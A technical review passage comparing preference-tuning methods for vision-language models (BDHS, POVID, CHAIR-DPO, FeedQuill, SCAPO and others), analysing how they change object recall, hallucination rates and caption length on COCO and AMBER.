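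Two of the wrong answers would be reasonable guesses for someone who can't see the picture. Where the correct answer describes a jetliner as blue and red, the BDHS version describes it as white. For a street sign that reads "Telegraph Hill" and "Greenwich Road", the model's answer describes an intersection of Broadway and Spring Street.

The method grew out of POVID's second stage, which adds noise to the image and has the model predict each word of the rejected answer separately, always given the correct preceding words. Amirloo and colleagues found that this often produced nonsense, such as a jetliner that is "blue. red." When they added such answers to the 5,000 POVID pairs, recall was 69.39, below the 71.80 from the POVID pairs alone.

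The paper also tests several versions of BDHS. The runs in the next table all use the same 5,000 images, prompts and chosen answers from POVID and differ only in the rejected answers.

| Source of the rejected answers | Recall |
|---|---|
| GPT-4V adds mistakes to the chosen answer (POVID) | 71.80 |
| The model completes sentences with 99% of the visual tokens hidden | 75.58 |
| The model completes sentences with all visual tokens hidden | 75.37 |
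| The model completes sentences with heavy noise over the image | 75.16 |
| The model writes the whole answer with 98% of the visual tokens hidden | 77.46 |

The last run has the highest recall in the study but the lowest score on the group's version of MMHal-Bench, a hallucination test with open questions about images.

### Selection and chance

The group searched over training settings for the offline, online and mixed methods and reported the best result for each. For DPO, the values they list give 432 possible combinations of learning rate, training length, batch size and $\beta$. They don't say how many combinations they ran or which benchmark they used to pick the best one. They also report no repeated runs with different random seeds, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

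Picking the best of many runs favours the tuned models if recall played any part in the choice, since the base model has only one score. If chance moved recall by a standard deviation of one point between otherwise identical runs, the best of 20 would score about 1.9 points above their average. That would account for all of IPO's 1.7-point gain but only about a quarter of BDHS's 7.4-point gain. The appendix gives a single value for most of the reinforcement-learning settings, so the settings for PPO and RLOO may have been searched less thoroughly than those for DPO, which could explain part of their shortfall.

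The BDHS gain also looks reliable because recall stayed between 74.5 and 77.5 across nine versions with different masks and noise levels. The versions aren't true repeats, but it is very unlikely that all nine would score so far above 68 by chance. The gain of 71 objects is also larger than the sampling error from using only about 300 photographs, whereas gaps of a point or two between methods could easily be due to chance.

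### What could raise recall

It helps to split recall into recognising an object and mentioning it. Let $s$ be the share of labelled objects that a model recognises, $m$ the share of recognised objects that it mentions, and $g$ the share of unrecognised objects that it names anyway, by guessing. Then

$$\text{Recall} = s\,m + (1-s)\,g$$

Nobody has measured these three numbers for the Apple models, but invented values show how different changes can produce the same recall. A model that recognises 80% of the objects, mentions 82% of those and correctly guesses 12% of the rest has a recall of 68%. If tuning raises the mention rate $m$ to 91.5% and changes nothing else, recall rises to 75.6%, the BDHS score. Raising the recognition rate $s$ to 91% instead gives about the same recall.

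Using the image more closely would raise $s$ and perhaps lower $g$. Longer answers would raise $m$ because they have room for more objects, and they might also raise $g$. Learning to list COCO categories would raise $m$ too, but only for the 80 object categories the score covers.

### Closer use of the image

Both POVID and BDHS aim to make the model rely more on the image. As evidence that POVID does this, Zhou and colleagues present attention maps, which show how much weight the model gives to each part of its input as it generates text. In their two examples, one from image description and one from question answering, LLaVA-1.5 puts more weight on the image after POVID tuning. Two examples are weak evidence for a general change, and more attention to the image doesn't establish that the image determined which objects the model named.

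The argument for BDHS is stronger. Its rejected answers contain guesses the model made with little access to the image, while its chosen answers contain what is in the image. Training a model to prefer the chosen answers should teach it to rely on the image over its guesses.

But the heavy-noise version of BDHS yields nearly the same recall, 75.16 against 75.58, although its rejected answers are mostly statements that the image is too blurry to judge. A model that learns not to call a clear image blurry learns very little about which objects are in the image. If recall depended on the contrast between real and imagined objects, these pairs should have raised it much less. The runs share their chosen answers, so those answers are the more likely source of the gain.

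The rejected answers still matter, since POVID's own pairs use the same chosen answers but yield only 71.80. This may be because GPT-4V's edits leave most of the text unchanged, so the model mainly learns to avoid the added errors, many of which are extra objects. BDHS pairs differ in more of their wording, so training can move the model further towards the chosen answer's way of describing a scene.

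The reward-model results are further evidence that a model can tell POVID's chosen answers from its rejected ones without detecting hallucinations. Amirloo and colleagues trained a reward model on POVID and tested it on pairs it hadn't seen. It picked the chosen answer in 99% of POVID pairs but in only 34% of RLHF-V pairs, which is worse than chance. The chosen answer is the unedited one in POVID but the edited one in RLHF-V. The group suspects that the reward model had learned to recognise unedited text, which would explain both results. A model trained with DPO can lower its loss in the same way.

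They tried to prevent shortcuts in another part of the study, where they had GPT-4 corrupt answers from VLFeedback. They asked it for errors that a reader couldn't spot without the image, and found in side experiments that more obvious errors made the tuned model worse. This precaution is sensible, but it only addresses the content of the errors, and a model could still pick up on the style of an edit.

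The comparison with larger models also suggests that better vision is unlikely to be the main cause. A model trained on 5,000 pairs, from data it had already seen, names 42 more objects than an untuned model almost five times its size. So little training probably would not improve recognition that much. It seems more likely that the small model already recognised many of those objects but left them out of its captions.

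None of this rules out a change in how the model uses the image. BDHS could teach the model a new habit of description and also make it rely more on the image.

### Longer answers

Amirloo and colleagues read higher recall mainly as a sign of fuller answers. They write that the higher recall of the BDHS models suggests "richer responses", and that another tuned model may give "more verbose responses, as indicated by higher recall". They infer length from the recall score, and their tables contain no word counts, so readers can't check whether the captions got longer or how many objects the model named per hundred words.

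RLHF-V fits this explanation well. Its chosen answers are short, at 64 words on average in the first release, and an editor who finds an imaginary object will often just delete it. A model trained on such pairs could well learn to write less and leave out anything doubtful. With RLHF-V, the score on LLaVABench-in-the-Wild, which rewards complete answers to open questions, fell from 80.85 to 70.58.

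Yu and colleagues had already seen how easily training changes the number of objects a model mentions. After they fine-tuned their model on 1,200 long descriptions by GPT-4V, it mentioned 1.8 times as many objects per answer. But the model had learned GPT-4V's detailed style without its ability to recognize objects, and the share of answers with an imaginary object rose from 21.9% to 45.2% in a human evaluation.

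POVID fits less well. GPT-4V had to keep the rejected answer similar to the chosen one, so the pairs don't obviously teach the model to prefer a particular length. In the boat example, the rejected description is longer (107 words against 89) because describing the fishing poles takes extra words. If many pairs are like this, the contrast between the answers would push the model towards shorter captions.

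The VLFeedback results also fit poorly with the length explanation. Li and colleagues warn that GPT-4V, the judge, may be biased towards detailed answers. Tuning on the full dataset raised the Apple model's score on LLaVABench-in-the-Wild to about 90.7, above that of the untuned 34B model, but its recall fell to 66.67. Its answers may well have become longer and more helpful without naming more COCO objects, for example by saying more about what is happening in the scene.

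In other models, too, recall doesn't simply follow caption length. In *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, Lee (2026) found that four tuned versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B lost recall although their captions averaged 75 to 93 words, against 90 for the base model. A POVID-tuned version didn't lose recall in the same tests. Length probably explains part of the drop with RLHF-V, but the content of the captions seems to matter more.

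### Learning to list COCO categories

POVID's chosen answers come from LLaVA-Instruct, which is closely tied to the recall score because of how it was made. *Visual Instruction Tuning* explains that a text-only version of GPT-4 wrote the answers. Instead of each photograph, it received the five human captions from COCO and a list of boxes giving each object's category and position. Its instructions were to answer as though it were looking at the image.

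The paper prints a full example for a photograph of people packing an SUV in an underground car park. The example lists twelve bounding boxes in five categories: person, backpack, suitcase, bicycle and car. GPT-4's detailed description mentions all five. None of the human captions mentions the bicycle, so GPT-4 must have taken that detail ("a bicycle can also be seen") from the boxes.

COCO recall is scored against the same annotations that GPT-4 was given, so GPT-4's description of that photograph would score 100%. A model trained on thousands of such descriptions can learn to mention every object of the kinds that COCO labels, including the background bicycle and the second backpack. Its recall on new COCO photographs would then rise even if it recognised the same objects as before.

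LLaVA-Instruct has 23,000 full descriptions among its 158,000 examples, so a random sample of 5,000 would contain about 730. The rest are conversations and reasoning questions, but GPT-4 wrote those from the same captions and boxes, and the conversations often ask which objects are present or how many there are.

Several of the Apple results are also consistent with category listing. Offline DPO on POVID, which trains on the LLaVA-Instruct answers, raises recall by 51 objects. Online DPO, PPO and RLOO use the same photographs without those answers, and none gains more than three objects. The group also ran BDHS on pairs from VLFeedback, apparently with chosen answers by LLaVA-1.5. Recall rose to 72.43, compared with 75.58 when the chosen answers came from LLaVA-Instruct. The smaller gain is still compatible with category listing, because LLaVA-1.5 was trained on LLaVA-Instruct and would have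 picked up some of the same answer patterns.

A further experiment with VLFeedback gave weaker but consistent evidence. When the group had GPT-4 corrupt the chosen answers, recall was 68.66 for pairs with varied prompts and 70.44 for pairs that used only prompts from LLaVA's training data. The difference is 17 objects, which is small enough to be chance.

LLaVA 1.6 could still learn from LLaVA-Instruct during DPO, even though it had already trained on that dataset. LLaVA-Instruct was only part of a larger training mixture, and the model could have ended up with a different style of description. DPO trains on the same answers several more times and explicitly raises their probability relative to an alternative, which can strengthen a tendency the model already has.

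Some of the test photographs may also have been in the training data. *LMMs-Eval* (2024) lists the 2014 edition of COCO among the datasets that share more than 20% of their material with LLaVA's training data. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) reports that COCO's 2017 training set includes the 2014 validation set. If LLaVA's developers took images from the 2017 training set and the Apple group tested on the 2014 validation set, a model could have been trained on photographs used in the test. When the whole image was hidden in BDHS, 7% of the model's freely written answers were still close to the correct ones. The group suggests that those answers were either easy to guess or remembered from training.

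Memory of particular photographs would also raise the base model's score, since that model had trained on the same data. Memory therefore explains a high score better than it explains a rise after tuning. Category listing depends only on shared labels, so it would affect even photographs that the model had never seen.

Checking the captions for objects that the score doesn't count could largely show why tuning raises recall. If a POVID-tuned model names more bicycles and backpacks, which COCO labels, but no more windows or doors, which it doesn't, the model has learned which objects COCO labels. If it names more of both kinds in captions of the same length, it has become more thorough or better at recognizing objects.

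## Preference-tuning results across other studies

In the Apple study, recall rose or fell depending on the preference data. In other studies it mostly falls, as it did for four of the five tuned versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B that Lee tested. Large gains in coverage come mostly from training that explicitly rewards a model for naming more of what is in the image. Nearly all of these results are for LLaVA models, and the newest model with before-and-after figures is Qwen2.5-VL-7B, from 2025.

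### AMBER and its Cover score

Many of these studies measure coverage on AMBER, a 2023 benchmark that needs no language model as a judge. Its captioning test has 1,004 images, each with a list of the objects in it. A program extracts the nouns from a model's caption and compares them with the list. The Cover score is

$$\text{Cover} = \frac{\text{listed objects that the caption mentions}}{\text{all listed objects}}$$

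AMBER also has its own version of CHAIR, the share of named objects that are absent.

Cover and COCO recall both measure the share of an image's listed objects that a caption mentions, but they use different lists, so their values aren't comparable. In Lee's tests, untuned LLaVA-1.5-7B has a COCO recall of 80.5% and a Cover of 51.8% on AMBER. The model names more correct objects on AMBER, and its score is lower mostly because AMBER's lists are longer. On COCO, it names 3.2 different objects per caption, of which 26.4% are absent from the image. That leaves about 2.4 correct objects, so a recall of 80.5% implies about 2.9 listed objects per image. On AMBER, it names 4.0 different objects per caption, of which 12.0% are absent. That leaves about 3.5 correct objects, so a Cover of 51.8% implies about 6.8 listed objects per image.

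Changes in COCO recall and Cover aren't interchangeable. One of the tuned models, RLAIF-V, lost 12.1 points of COCO recall but only 1.8 points of Cover.

### Coverage before and after tuning

The table below combines results from three studies. Lee gave every model the same prompt, "Please describe this image in detail", and a limit of 512 tokens. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization* (Compagnoni, Caffagni et al., 2025) introduces CHAIR-DPO and lists AMBER scores for several other methods. In *Beyond Saying Less* (2026), Long, Zhang and colleagues tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B on its own answers, with a larger Qwen model as the judge.

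Long and colleagues give most of their results as a single caption score $S$, the harmonic mean of Cover $C$ and object precision $P$. Solving $S = 2PC/(P+C)$ for Cover gives

$$C = \frac{SP}{2P - S}$$

If tuning didn't make hallucination worse, $P$ lies between the base model's 95.1% and 100%, so Cover can be calculated to within about two points. The ranges in the table come from this calculation.

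| Study | Base model | Method | Source of the pairs | AMBER hallucination rate | COCO recall | AMBER Cover | Words per caption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee | LLaVA-1.5-7B | RLAIF-V | Feedback from open models | 7.5 → 3.0 | 80.5 → 68.4 | 51.8 → 50.0 | 90 → 93 |
| Lee | LLaVA-1.5-7B | CHAIR-DPO | Own answers, ranked by CHAIR | 7.5 → 3.1 | 80.5 → 65.1 | 51.8 → 46.6 | 90 → 78 |
| Lee | LLaVA-1.5-7B | CSR | Own answers, ranked by the model itself and an image–text matching score | 7.5 → 4.4 | 80.5 → 66.0 | 51.8 → 45.1 | 90 → 75 |
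| Lee | LLaVA-1.5-7B | HA-DPO | Answers with inserted mistakes | 7.5 → 6.6 | 80.5 → 76.2 | 51.8 → 49.8 | 90 → 84 |
| Lee | LLaVA-1.5-7B | POVID | Good answers with mistakes added by GPT-4V | 7.5 → 9.8 | 80.5 → 81.4 | 51.8 → 52.4 | 90 → 97 |
| Compagnoni and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | HALVA | Feedback on single phrases | 7.6 → 6.6 | – | 51.7 → 53.0 | – |
| Compagnoni and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | mDPO | Pairs of answers and pairs of images | 7.6 → 4.4 | – | 51.7 → 52.4 | – |
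| Compagnoni and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | MFPO | Pairs of answers and pairs of images | 7.6 → 4.1 | – | 51.7 → 55.7 | – |
| Compagnoni and colleagues | LLaVA-MORE-8B | CHAIR-DPO | Own answers, ranked by CHAIR | 8.1 → 2.6 | – | 53.2 → 49.7 | – |
| Long and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | DPO | Own answers, judged by Qwen3.6-27B | – | – | 64.0 → 64–66 | – |
| Long and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | mDPO | As above | – | – | 64.0 → 62–64 | – |
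| Long and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | SymMPO | As above | – | – | 64.0 → 61–63 | – |
| Long and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | OPA-DPO | As above | – | – | 64.0 → 51–53 | – |

The losses are common but not universal. Lee also cites two studies that found lower Cover after tuning: CHiP (2025), on LLaVA-1.6 with captions of similar length, and a 2026 study of LLaVA-1.5-7B by Alqahtani, Alharthi and Behzad. By contrast, *MCM-DPO* (2025) cut the share of LLaVA-1.6's AMBER captions with a hallucination by 42.6%, to 27.9%, while Cover stayed the same or rose slightly.

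POVID's higher coverage seems to come at least partly from the tuned model writing more in general. The model wrote longer captions and named more absent objects on AMBER, and the share of its COCO captions with at least one absent object rose from 47.2% to 58.0%.

mDPO and MFPO have a better claim to have improved the use of the image. Ordinary DPO compares two answers to the same image. These methods add a comparison between two images for the same answer. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *RE-ALIGN*, use a term of this kind, which in the notation of the DPO loss is

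$$L_{\text{image}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[h(y^+ \mid x) - h(y^+ \mid x')\big]\Big)$$

where $x'$ is the same prompt with a different image. mDPO makes the second image by cropping the first at random, and RE-ALIGN searches for a similar photograph. To lower this loss, the model has to make the correct answer more likely with the right image than with the wrong one, so here the training signal does concern dependence on the image. Both mDPO and MFPO cut hallucination on LLaVA-1.5-7B without losing Cover. But mDPO had no such advantage on Qwen2.5-VL, where plain DPO kept Cover at least as high, and Xing and colleagues judged hallucination with yes/no tests that don't measure coverage.

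### CHAIR-DPO

CHAIR-DPO uses the hallucination rate to choose the better answer. Compagnoni and colleagues took images and prompts from LLaVA's training data and had the model write two answers to each prompt. An object detector trained on the COCO categories listed the objects in each image. The answer with the lower $\text{CHAIR}_i$, the share of object mentions absent from that list, became the chosen answer, and the other became the rejected one.

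This rule ignores what an answer leaves out. Suppose one answer names six objects, five of which are in the image, and another correctly names only a dog. Their rates are 1/6 and 0, so the second answer wins.

Compagnoni and colleagues discarded pairs in which both answers had the same rate. This removed nearly 90% of the data and left about 70,000 pairs for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The filter suited their purpose, since a tie gives no reason to prefer either answer. But the discarded pairs must have included some in which both answers were free of errors and one described more of the image. Those were the pairs that could have trained the model to give more complete descriptions, and the detector's list would have been enough to break the ties by recall.

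CHAIR-DPO reduced the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's AMBER captions with a hallucination from 35.0% to 14.7%, but Cover also fell, from 51.7% to 46.6%. This was at the weakest of three settings of $\beta$, the parameter that limits drift from the base model. At the strongest setting, 18.4% of captions had a hallucination and Cover was 48.7%. Training on the unfiltered data at the weakest setting gave a Cover of 48.4% instead of 46.6%, with slightly more hallucination.

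Compagnoni and colleagues acknowledge the trade-off and consider it a good balance. They compare it with REVERSE, another training method, which reached a hallucination figure of 10.2% but cut Cover to 26.9%. They also tested captions on COCO photographs but didn't report recall. Lee later measured it and found that it fell from 80.5% to 65.1%, a much larger drop than on AMBER.

Lee's figures work out to about 235 labelled objects and 85 absent ones per 100 captions for the base model, and about 195 and 15 for the CHAIR-DPO model. The CHAIR-DPO model names about 70 fewer absent objects but also 40 fewer labelled ones, a tradeoff many users would accept. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, falls only slightly, from 76.9 to 76.5. None of the four models that lost recall had a statistically clear gain in F1.

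The true objects lost after preference tuning are mostly those that appear late in the base model's captions. Lee ordered the objects in each base caption by first mention and divided them into thirds. Captions from RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR omitted 3% to 7% of the labelled objects in the first third but 36% to 51% of those in the last.

An example from Compagnoni and colleagues shows the same thing in a single image. For a picture of a woman painting a wall, the base model hallucinates two more people and a chair, and also mentions a couch, which the paper doesn't mark as an error. The tuned model omits all of these and adds that the woman is wearing glasses. COCO recall would reflect the omitted couch but not the added glasses, because glasses aren't among COCO's 80 categories.

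### Why a reward for recall alone can be gamed

Rewarding recall, the obvious remedy, would not discourage false mentions. A model could score 100% by ending every caption with all 80 COCO categories. Since images contain an average of 3.5 categories, only about 4% of the objects it named would be there. A model could also inflate recall more subtly by mentioning an oven, a sink and a refrigerator in every kitchen caption, whether or not they are visible.

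A penalty for false objects fixes the crude version. Suppose a correct mention earns $g$, a false one costs $c$, and the model puts the probability that the object is present at $q$. Naming the object pays on average if $qg > (1-q)c$, or

$$q > \frac{c}{g+c}$$

If a correct mention earns as much as a false one loses, the model should name every object to which it assigns a probability $q$ above one half. Listing all 80 COCO categories is therefore not the best strategy. But $q$ can come from context as well as from the object itself, as when a model infers chairs from a dining table. A reward that balances correctness and coverage therefore produces better descriptions but doesn't guarantee that each word depends on the object it names.

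### FeedQuill and DCScore

Ye, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Painting with Words*, tested the two kinds of reward separately and together. In their method, FeedQuill, a model writes several answers to each prompt. A language model splits each answer into the smallest statements that make sense alone, and several multimodal models check every statement against the image. Each answer gets two scores, the share of its statements that are correct and the number of statements. Ye and colleagues trained a reward model on each score, then tuned the original model with PPO to raise the sum of the two rewards.

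The number of statements isn't recall, since it includes false ones, but it can be gamed in the same way. The results for LLaVA-1.5 on the group's captioning benchmark were:

| Reward | 7B model | 13B model |
|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 24.5 | 25.6 |
| Correctness only | 25.2 | 26.2 |
| Number of statements only | 10.0 | 15.1 |
| Both | 34.5 | 37.7 |

Rewarding only the number of statements made the captions much worse, which Ye and colleagues attributed to the lack of any check on correctness. Rewarding only correctness hardly helped, but combining the two rewards produced a large gain.

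The benchmark uses the group's own metric, DCScore, which also splits captions into statements. People wrote detailed reference descriptions of 400 images, with some help from models. GPT-4o checks whether each statement in the model's caption is true, and a language model checks whether it matches the reference. If the reference has $n$ statements and the caption has $m$ that match it and $e$ further correct ones, then

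$$\text{recall} = \frac{m + e}{n + e}$$

Precision is the share of the caption's statements that are correct. Suppose the reference has 20 statements and the caption has 12, of which 6 match the reference, 4 are correct additions and 2 are false. Precision is 10/12, or 83%, and recall is 10/24, or 42%. Without credit for the additions, recall would be 6/20, or 30%. DCScore can therefore give credit for correct details missing from the reference, while COCO recall counts only what its labels cover. The final score averages two F1 scores, one for all statements and one for only those that describe the image.

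Ye and colleagues had annotators rate 500 captions to test whether DCScore agrees with human judgment. (The paper has an "X" where the number of annotators should be.) DCScore's correlation with the ratings was 0.66, against 0.42 for the best of the other metrics they tried. A correlation of 0.66 accounts for about 44% of the variation in the ratings, which is good agreement for a caption metric but far from enough to replace human raters. The correlation fell to 0.55 when the references were short COCO-style captions. The comparison didn't include CHAIR or COCO recall.

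FeedQuill's gain on DCScore probably overstates the improvement somewhat, because the reward and the metric both split captions into statements and have models check them. On Object HalBench, the share of object mentions that named something absent from the photograph fell from 25.3% to 2.6%. Ye and colleagues didn't report recall on those photographs, so we can't tell how many COCO objects the tuned model left out.

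### Coverage rewards on Qwen2.5-VL

Long and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on a newer model. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with three versions of GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces the ones with above-average reward. All three lowered the caption score. The version called DAPO did worst, with its COCO score falling from 73.2 to 51.8. If hallucination got no worse, recall must have fallen from 64.3% to between 35% and 37%.

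Long and colleagues blame the practice of giving one reward to a whole answer. A single false object then counts against every correct statement around it, and the model learns to make fewer claims. Their alternative, SCAPO, rewards each short segment of a sentence separately:

- A segment with any false object gets a penalty, whatever else it contains.
- A segment with only correct objects gets a reward, which is larger for objects that the answer hasn't mentioned before.
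- A segment with no objects gets a penalty, so that the model doesn't fill its answer with safe generalities.

The rewards need labels that show which objects are present in each image. Long and colleagues ran SCAPO once with the standard COCO labels and once with a larger set of 160 objects, drawn from those Qwen2.5-VL tends to mention. For the larger set, Qwen3.6-27B marked each object as present or absent in 5,000 COCO training images, and people checked samples of these labels.

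| Training | Recall on COCO labels | Recall on the 160 labels | AMBER Cover | Hallucination rate on COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.3 | 50.5 | 64.0 | 15.1 |
| SCAPO with COCO labels | 78.8 | 52.0 | 66.1 | 13.9 |
| SCAPO with the 160 labels | 73.7 | 69.6 | 73.2 | 13.4 |

When the rewards came from COCO labels, COCO recall rose by 14.5 points, but recall on the larger set rose by only 1.5. The model learned to name the objects COCO labels, and very little of this carried over to other objects. If the larger set includes most of the COCO categories, the model must have become less likely to name the other objects in that set. Anyone comparing the two runs by COCO recall alone would have picked the one with the narrower improvement.

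The same effect raises the 69.6% in the last row, since the model trained on those labels. AMBER is the fairer test because neither run used its labels. On AMBER, the larger set gave a gain of 9.2 points, compared with 2.1 for the smaller set.

This experiment supports the suspicion that POVID and BDHS raised recall in the Apple study partly by teaching the model which objects are labelled in COCO. It doesn't prove this, because SCAPO rewards the model directly for labelled objects, while the Apple models only imitated descriptions written from the labels.

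Other recent work on captions also combines rewards for coverage and correctness. *CCCaption* (2026) has one reward for how many of the image's facts a caption covers and another for how many of the caption's facts the image supports. *BalCapRL* (2026) adds a reward for clear and fluent language, because a caption can be correct and complete but badly written. *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (2026) adds separate terms for the middle of the caption, its end and its length. For video captions, *CineCap* (2026) reports that a direct coverage reward could hold back accuracy by encouraging statements that the model couldn't yet get right, so it applies the coverage reward only to captions that are already accurate enough.

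### Missing figures and conflicting results

Of the eight studies discussed here that tune models against hallucination or retest tuned ones, three report recall on COCO: Long and colleagues, Lee, and *Metric-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Object Hallucination Reduction in LVLM-Based Image Captioning* (2026). Compagnoni and colleagues and *MCM-DPO* report only AMBER Cover, and the other three give neither score in their main results. Papers about coverage are over-represented in this small group, so papers in the field as a whole probably omit recall more often.

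A missing coverage score matters most when the reported improvement is large. In *Adaptive Hallucination Alleviation in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues cut the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's COCO captions with a hallucination from 47.3% to 4.1%. They conclude that their method ties the model's text more closely to the image. That may be true, but a model that mentioned far fewer objects could produce the same figure. They also ran the method on three other model families, including an early Qwen-VL, again without a coverage score.

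The evidence on how preference tuning affects coverage comes from LLaVA-class models and one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which its developer has since replaced several times. None of these studies reports coverage before and after tuning for an InternVL model, a later Qwen model or any leading closed model. Larger models may lose less coverage because they have fewer false objects to suppress, but nobody has shown this.

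Comparisons across papers are also less reliable than the table makes them look. The share of COCO captions with at least one absent object, for LLaVA-1.5-7B before and after tuning on POVID, is a good example:

| Study | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | 47.8 | 31.8 |
| Xu and colleagues | 47.3 | 33.2 |
| Compagnoni and colleagues | 47.4 | 50.7 |
| Lee | 47.2 | 58.0 |

All four studies start from nearly the same figure, but two report a large improvement and the other two report worse hallucination. They used different photographs, prompts and ways of extracting objects, and perhaps not exactly the same model. Any of these differences could explain the conflicting results, but we can't separate their effects using these papers.

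The levels of recall are no easier to compare. Lee's untuned LLaVA-1.5-7B has a recall of 80.5%, while the newer LLaVA 1.6-7B has 68.1% in the Apple study. It would be a mistake to conclude that the older model sees better. Only a comparison of a tuned model with its own base model, on the same photographs and with the same prompt and length limit, shows what tuning did to coverage. Even that leaves open how much of the change is a matter of saying more or less. Methods that change only how a model picks its words, with no training at all, also tend to move hallucination and recall together, with a correlation of 0.73 on COCO captions in tests by Fazli, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Does Playing it Safe Count as Faithfulness?*

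## Experiments that change caption length

A model's recall depends heavily on how long its captions are. When Lee made LLaVA-1.5-7B stop earlier, cutting its captions from about 90 words to 48, COCO recall fell from 80.5% to 65.0% with no change to the model's weights. This 15.5-point drop is larger than the gap between the best and worst runs in the Apple study. But length doesn't explain all differences in recall, because some tuned models write captions as long as the base model's and still name fewer objects. Making these models write more recovers very few of the missing objects.

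### The cost of naming one more object

Suppose a photograph shows a woman in a café, with the labels person, dining table, laptop, cup, chair and handbag. Here are three captions of increasing length, with each category counted once:

| Caption | Objects named | Correct | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A woman uses a laptop at a table." | 3 | 3 | 50% | 100% | 67% |
| The same, plus "Beside her are a cup, a phone, a book and an empty chair." | 7 | 5 | 83% | 71% | 77% |
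| Both of these, plus "A bottle and a potted plant stand by the window." | 9 | 5 | 83% | 56% | 67% |

The second caption adds the cup and the chair, but also a phone and a book that aren't there. The third adds only false objects. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision $P$ and recall $R$. If a caption names $n$ objects, $c$ of them correctly, and the photograph has $l$ labels, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2c}{n+l}$$

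Naming one more object adds 1 to $n$, and adds 1 to $c$ with some probability $q$. A little algebra shows that this raises F1 on average whenever

$$q > \frac{F_1}{2}$$

The base LLaVA-1.5-7B has an F1 of 77%, so its break-even point is about 38%. Naming an object can therefore raise F1 even when the object is more likely absent than present.

### Stopping the same model earlier

At each step, a language model can choose a special token that ends the text. Lee added a constant to that token's score. A positive constant makes the model stop earlier, and a negative one makes it stop later. If the model always picks the highest-scoring token, a caption stopped early is the first part of the normal one, so a single run gives the results for every positive constant.

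Lee used this to compare four tuned models with their base model at equal recall, choosing for each tuned model the constant that lowered the base model's recall to match. $\text{CHAIR}_i$ is the share of object mentions that are false.

| Tuned model | Recall | $\text{CHAIR}_i$, tuned | $\text{CHAIR}_i$, base stopped early | Words, tuned | Words, base stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HA-DPO | 76% | 12.1 | 10.6 | 84 | 67 |
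| RLAIF-V | 68% | 3.4 | 7.6 | 93 | about 52 |
| CSR | 66% | 5.5 | 6.8 | 75 | 49 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 65% | 3.9 | 6.3 | 78 | 48 |

The unaltered base model had a $\text{CHAIR}_i$ of 14.4. Stopping its captions early reproduced 61% of RLAIF-V's improvement, 77% of CHAIR-DPO's and 86% of CSR's. On a second set of 500 photographs, the shares were 58%, 61% and 74%. HA-DPO did no better than early stopping.

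The end of a long caption also contains few real objects. Cutting the base model's captions from 90 words to 67 lowers recall by 4 points, and cutting them further to 48 lowers it by another 11.

Repetition explains part of the advantage that remains at equal recall. CHAIR-DPO's captions contain 5.9 object mentions on average, compared with 4.2 for the early-stopped base model, and each correct repeat lowers $\text{CHAIR}_i$ without adding information. The share of captions with any false object is less sensitive to repetition. On that measure, CSR has no advantage (21.0% against 20.0%), while RLAIF-V keeps a clear one (14.8% against 22.4%).

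### Making tuned models write more

Making the tuned models stop later restored little of their lost recall, which suggests that stopping too soon was not the only cause. Lee used a negative constant to delay stopping in RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR, and they recovered 2%, 9% and 4% of the lost recall, respectively. Between 94% and 96% of the extra object mentions repeated a category already in the caption, and one caption grew by 50 words without naming anything new.

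The base model's caption of the same photograph names almost half of the labelled categories that the tuned models miss. Tuning seems to have made the models less likely to name certain objects in captions of any length.

Lee then put back some of those objects, the ones that the base model had named with high confidence, by appending a stock sentence for each ("There is also a … in the image"). Recall returned to within a point of the base model's. Only 41% to 45% of the added objects were correct, but that is above the break-even point of about 38%, and F1 rose as predicted, by 1.2 to 2.4 points. The smallest gain could be chance.

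### Token limits and sentence filters

A simpler way to control length is to cap the number of tokens. Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026), in *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, did this with LLaVA-1.5-7B. As the cap rose from 64 tokens to 80 and then 128, the average caption grew from 50 words to 61 and then 84. The share of captions with a false object rose from 28% to 37% and then 51%.

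Sandhu and colleagues also tuned a small part of the model, using COCO's short human captions as the chosen answers and penalizing object words when the model's attention to the image was low. In the main test, this cut the share of captions with a false object from 37% to 23%, but captions shrank from 61 words to 30 and recall fell from 78% to 70%. They argue that cutting captions off doesn't alone explain the gain, because the gain appears at every cap and reaches 58% at 128 tokens.

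However, a cap limits only the maximum length, and at each cap the tuned model's captions are little more than half as long as the base model's. The closest reported match in length is between the tuned model at 128 tokens (44 words) and the base model at 64 (50 words). At these settings, the reduction is 23%, from 28.0% to 21.5%. The difference in $\text{CHAIR}_i$, 9.2 against 10.7, is small enough that it could be due to chance. The tuned model may still be somewhat more accurate, but most of the headline gain disappears when the captions are similar in length.

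Sun, Atarashi and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, removed whole sentences instead. They trained a small classifier to estimate how much of each sentence was accurate, then deleted sentences that scored below a threshold. Raising the threshold produces a curve:

| Threshold | Words | Recall | $\text{CHAIR}_i$ | Captions with a false object |
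|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 89 | 79.5 | 13.6 | 47.2 |
| 0.5 | 77 | 73.8 | 9.9 | 34.0 |
| 0.6 | 70 | 70.6 | 8.6 | 28.8 |
| 0.7 | 63 | 66.3 | 7.1 | 22.2 |
| 0.8 | 55 | 61.1 | 5.3 | 16.2 |

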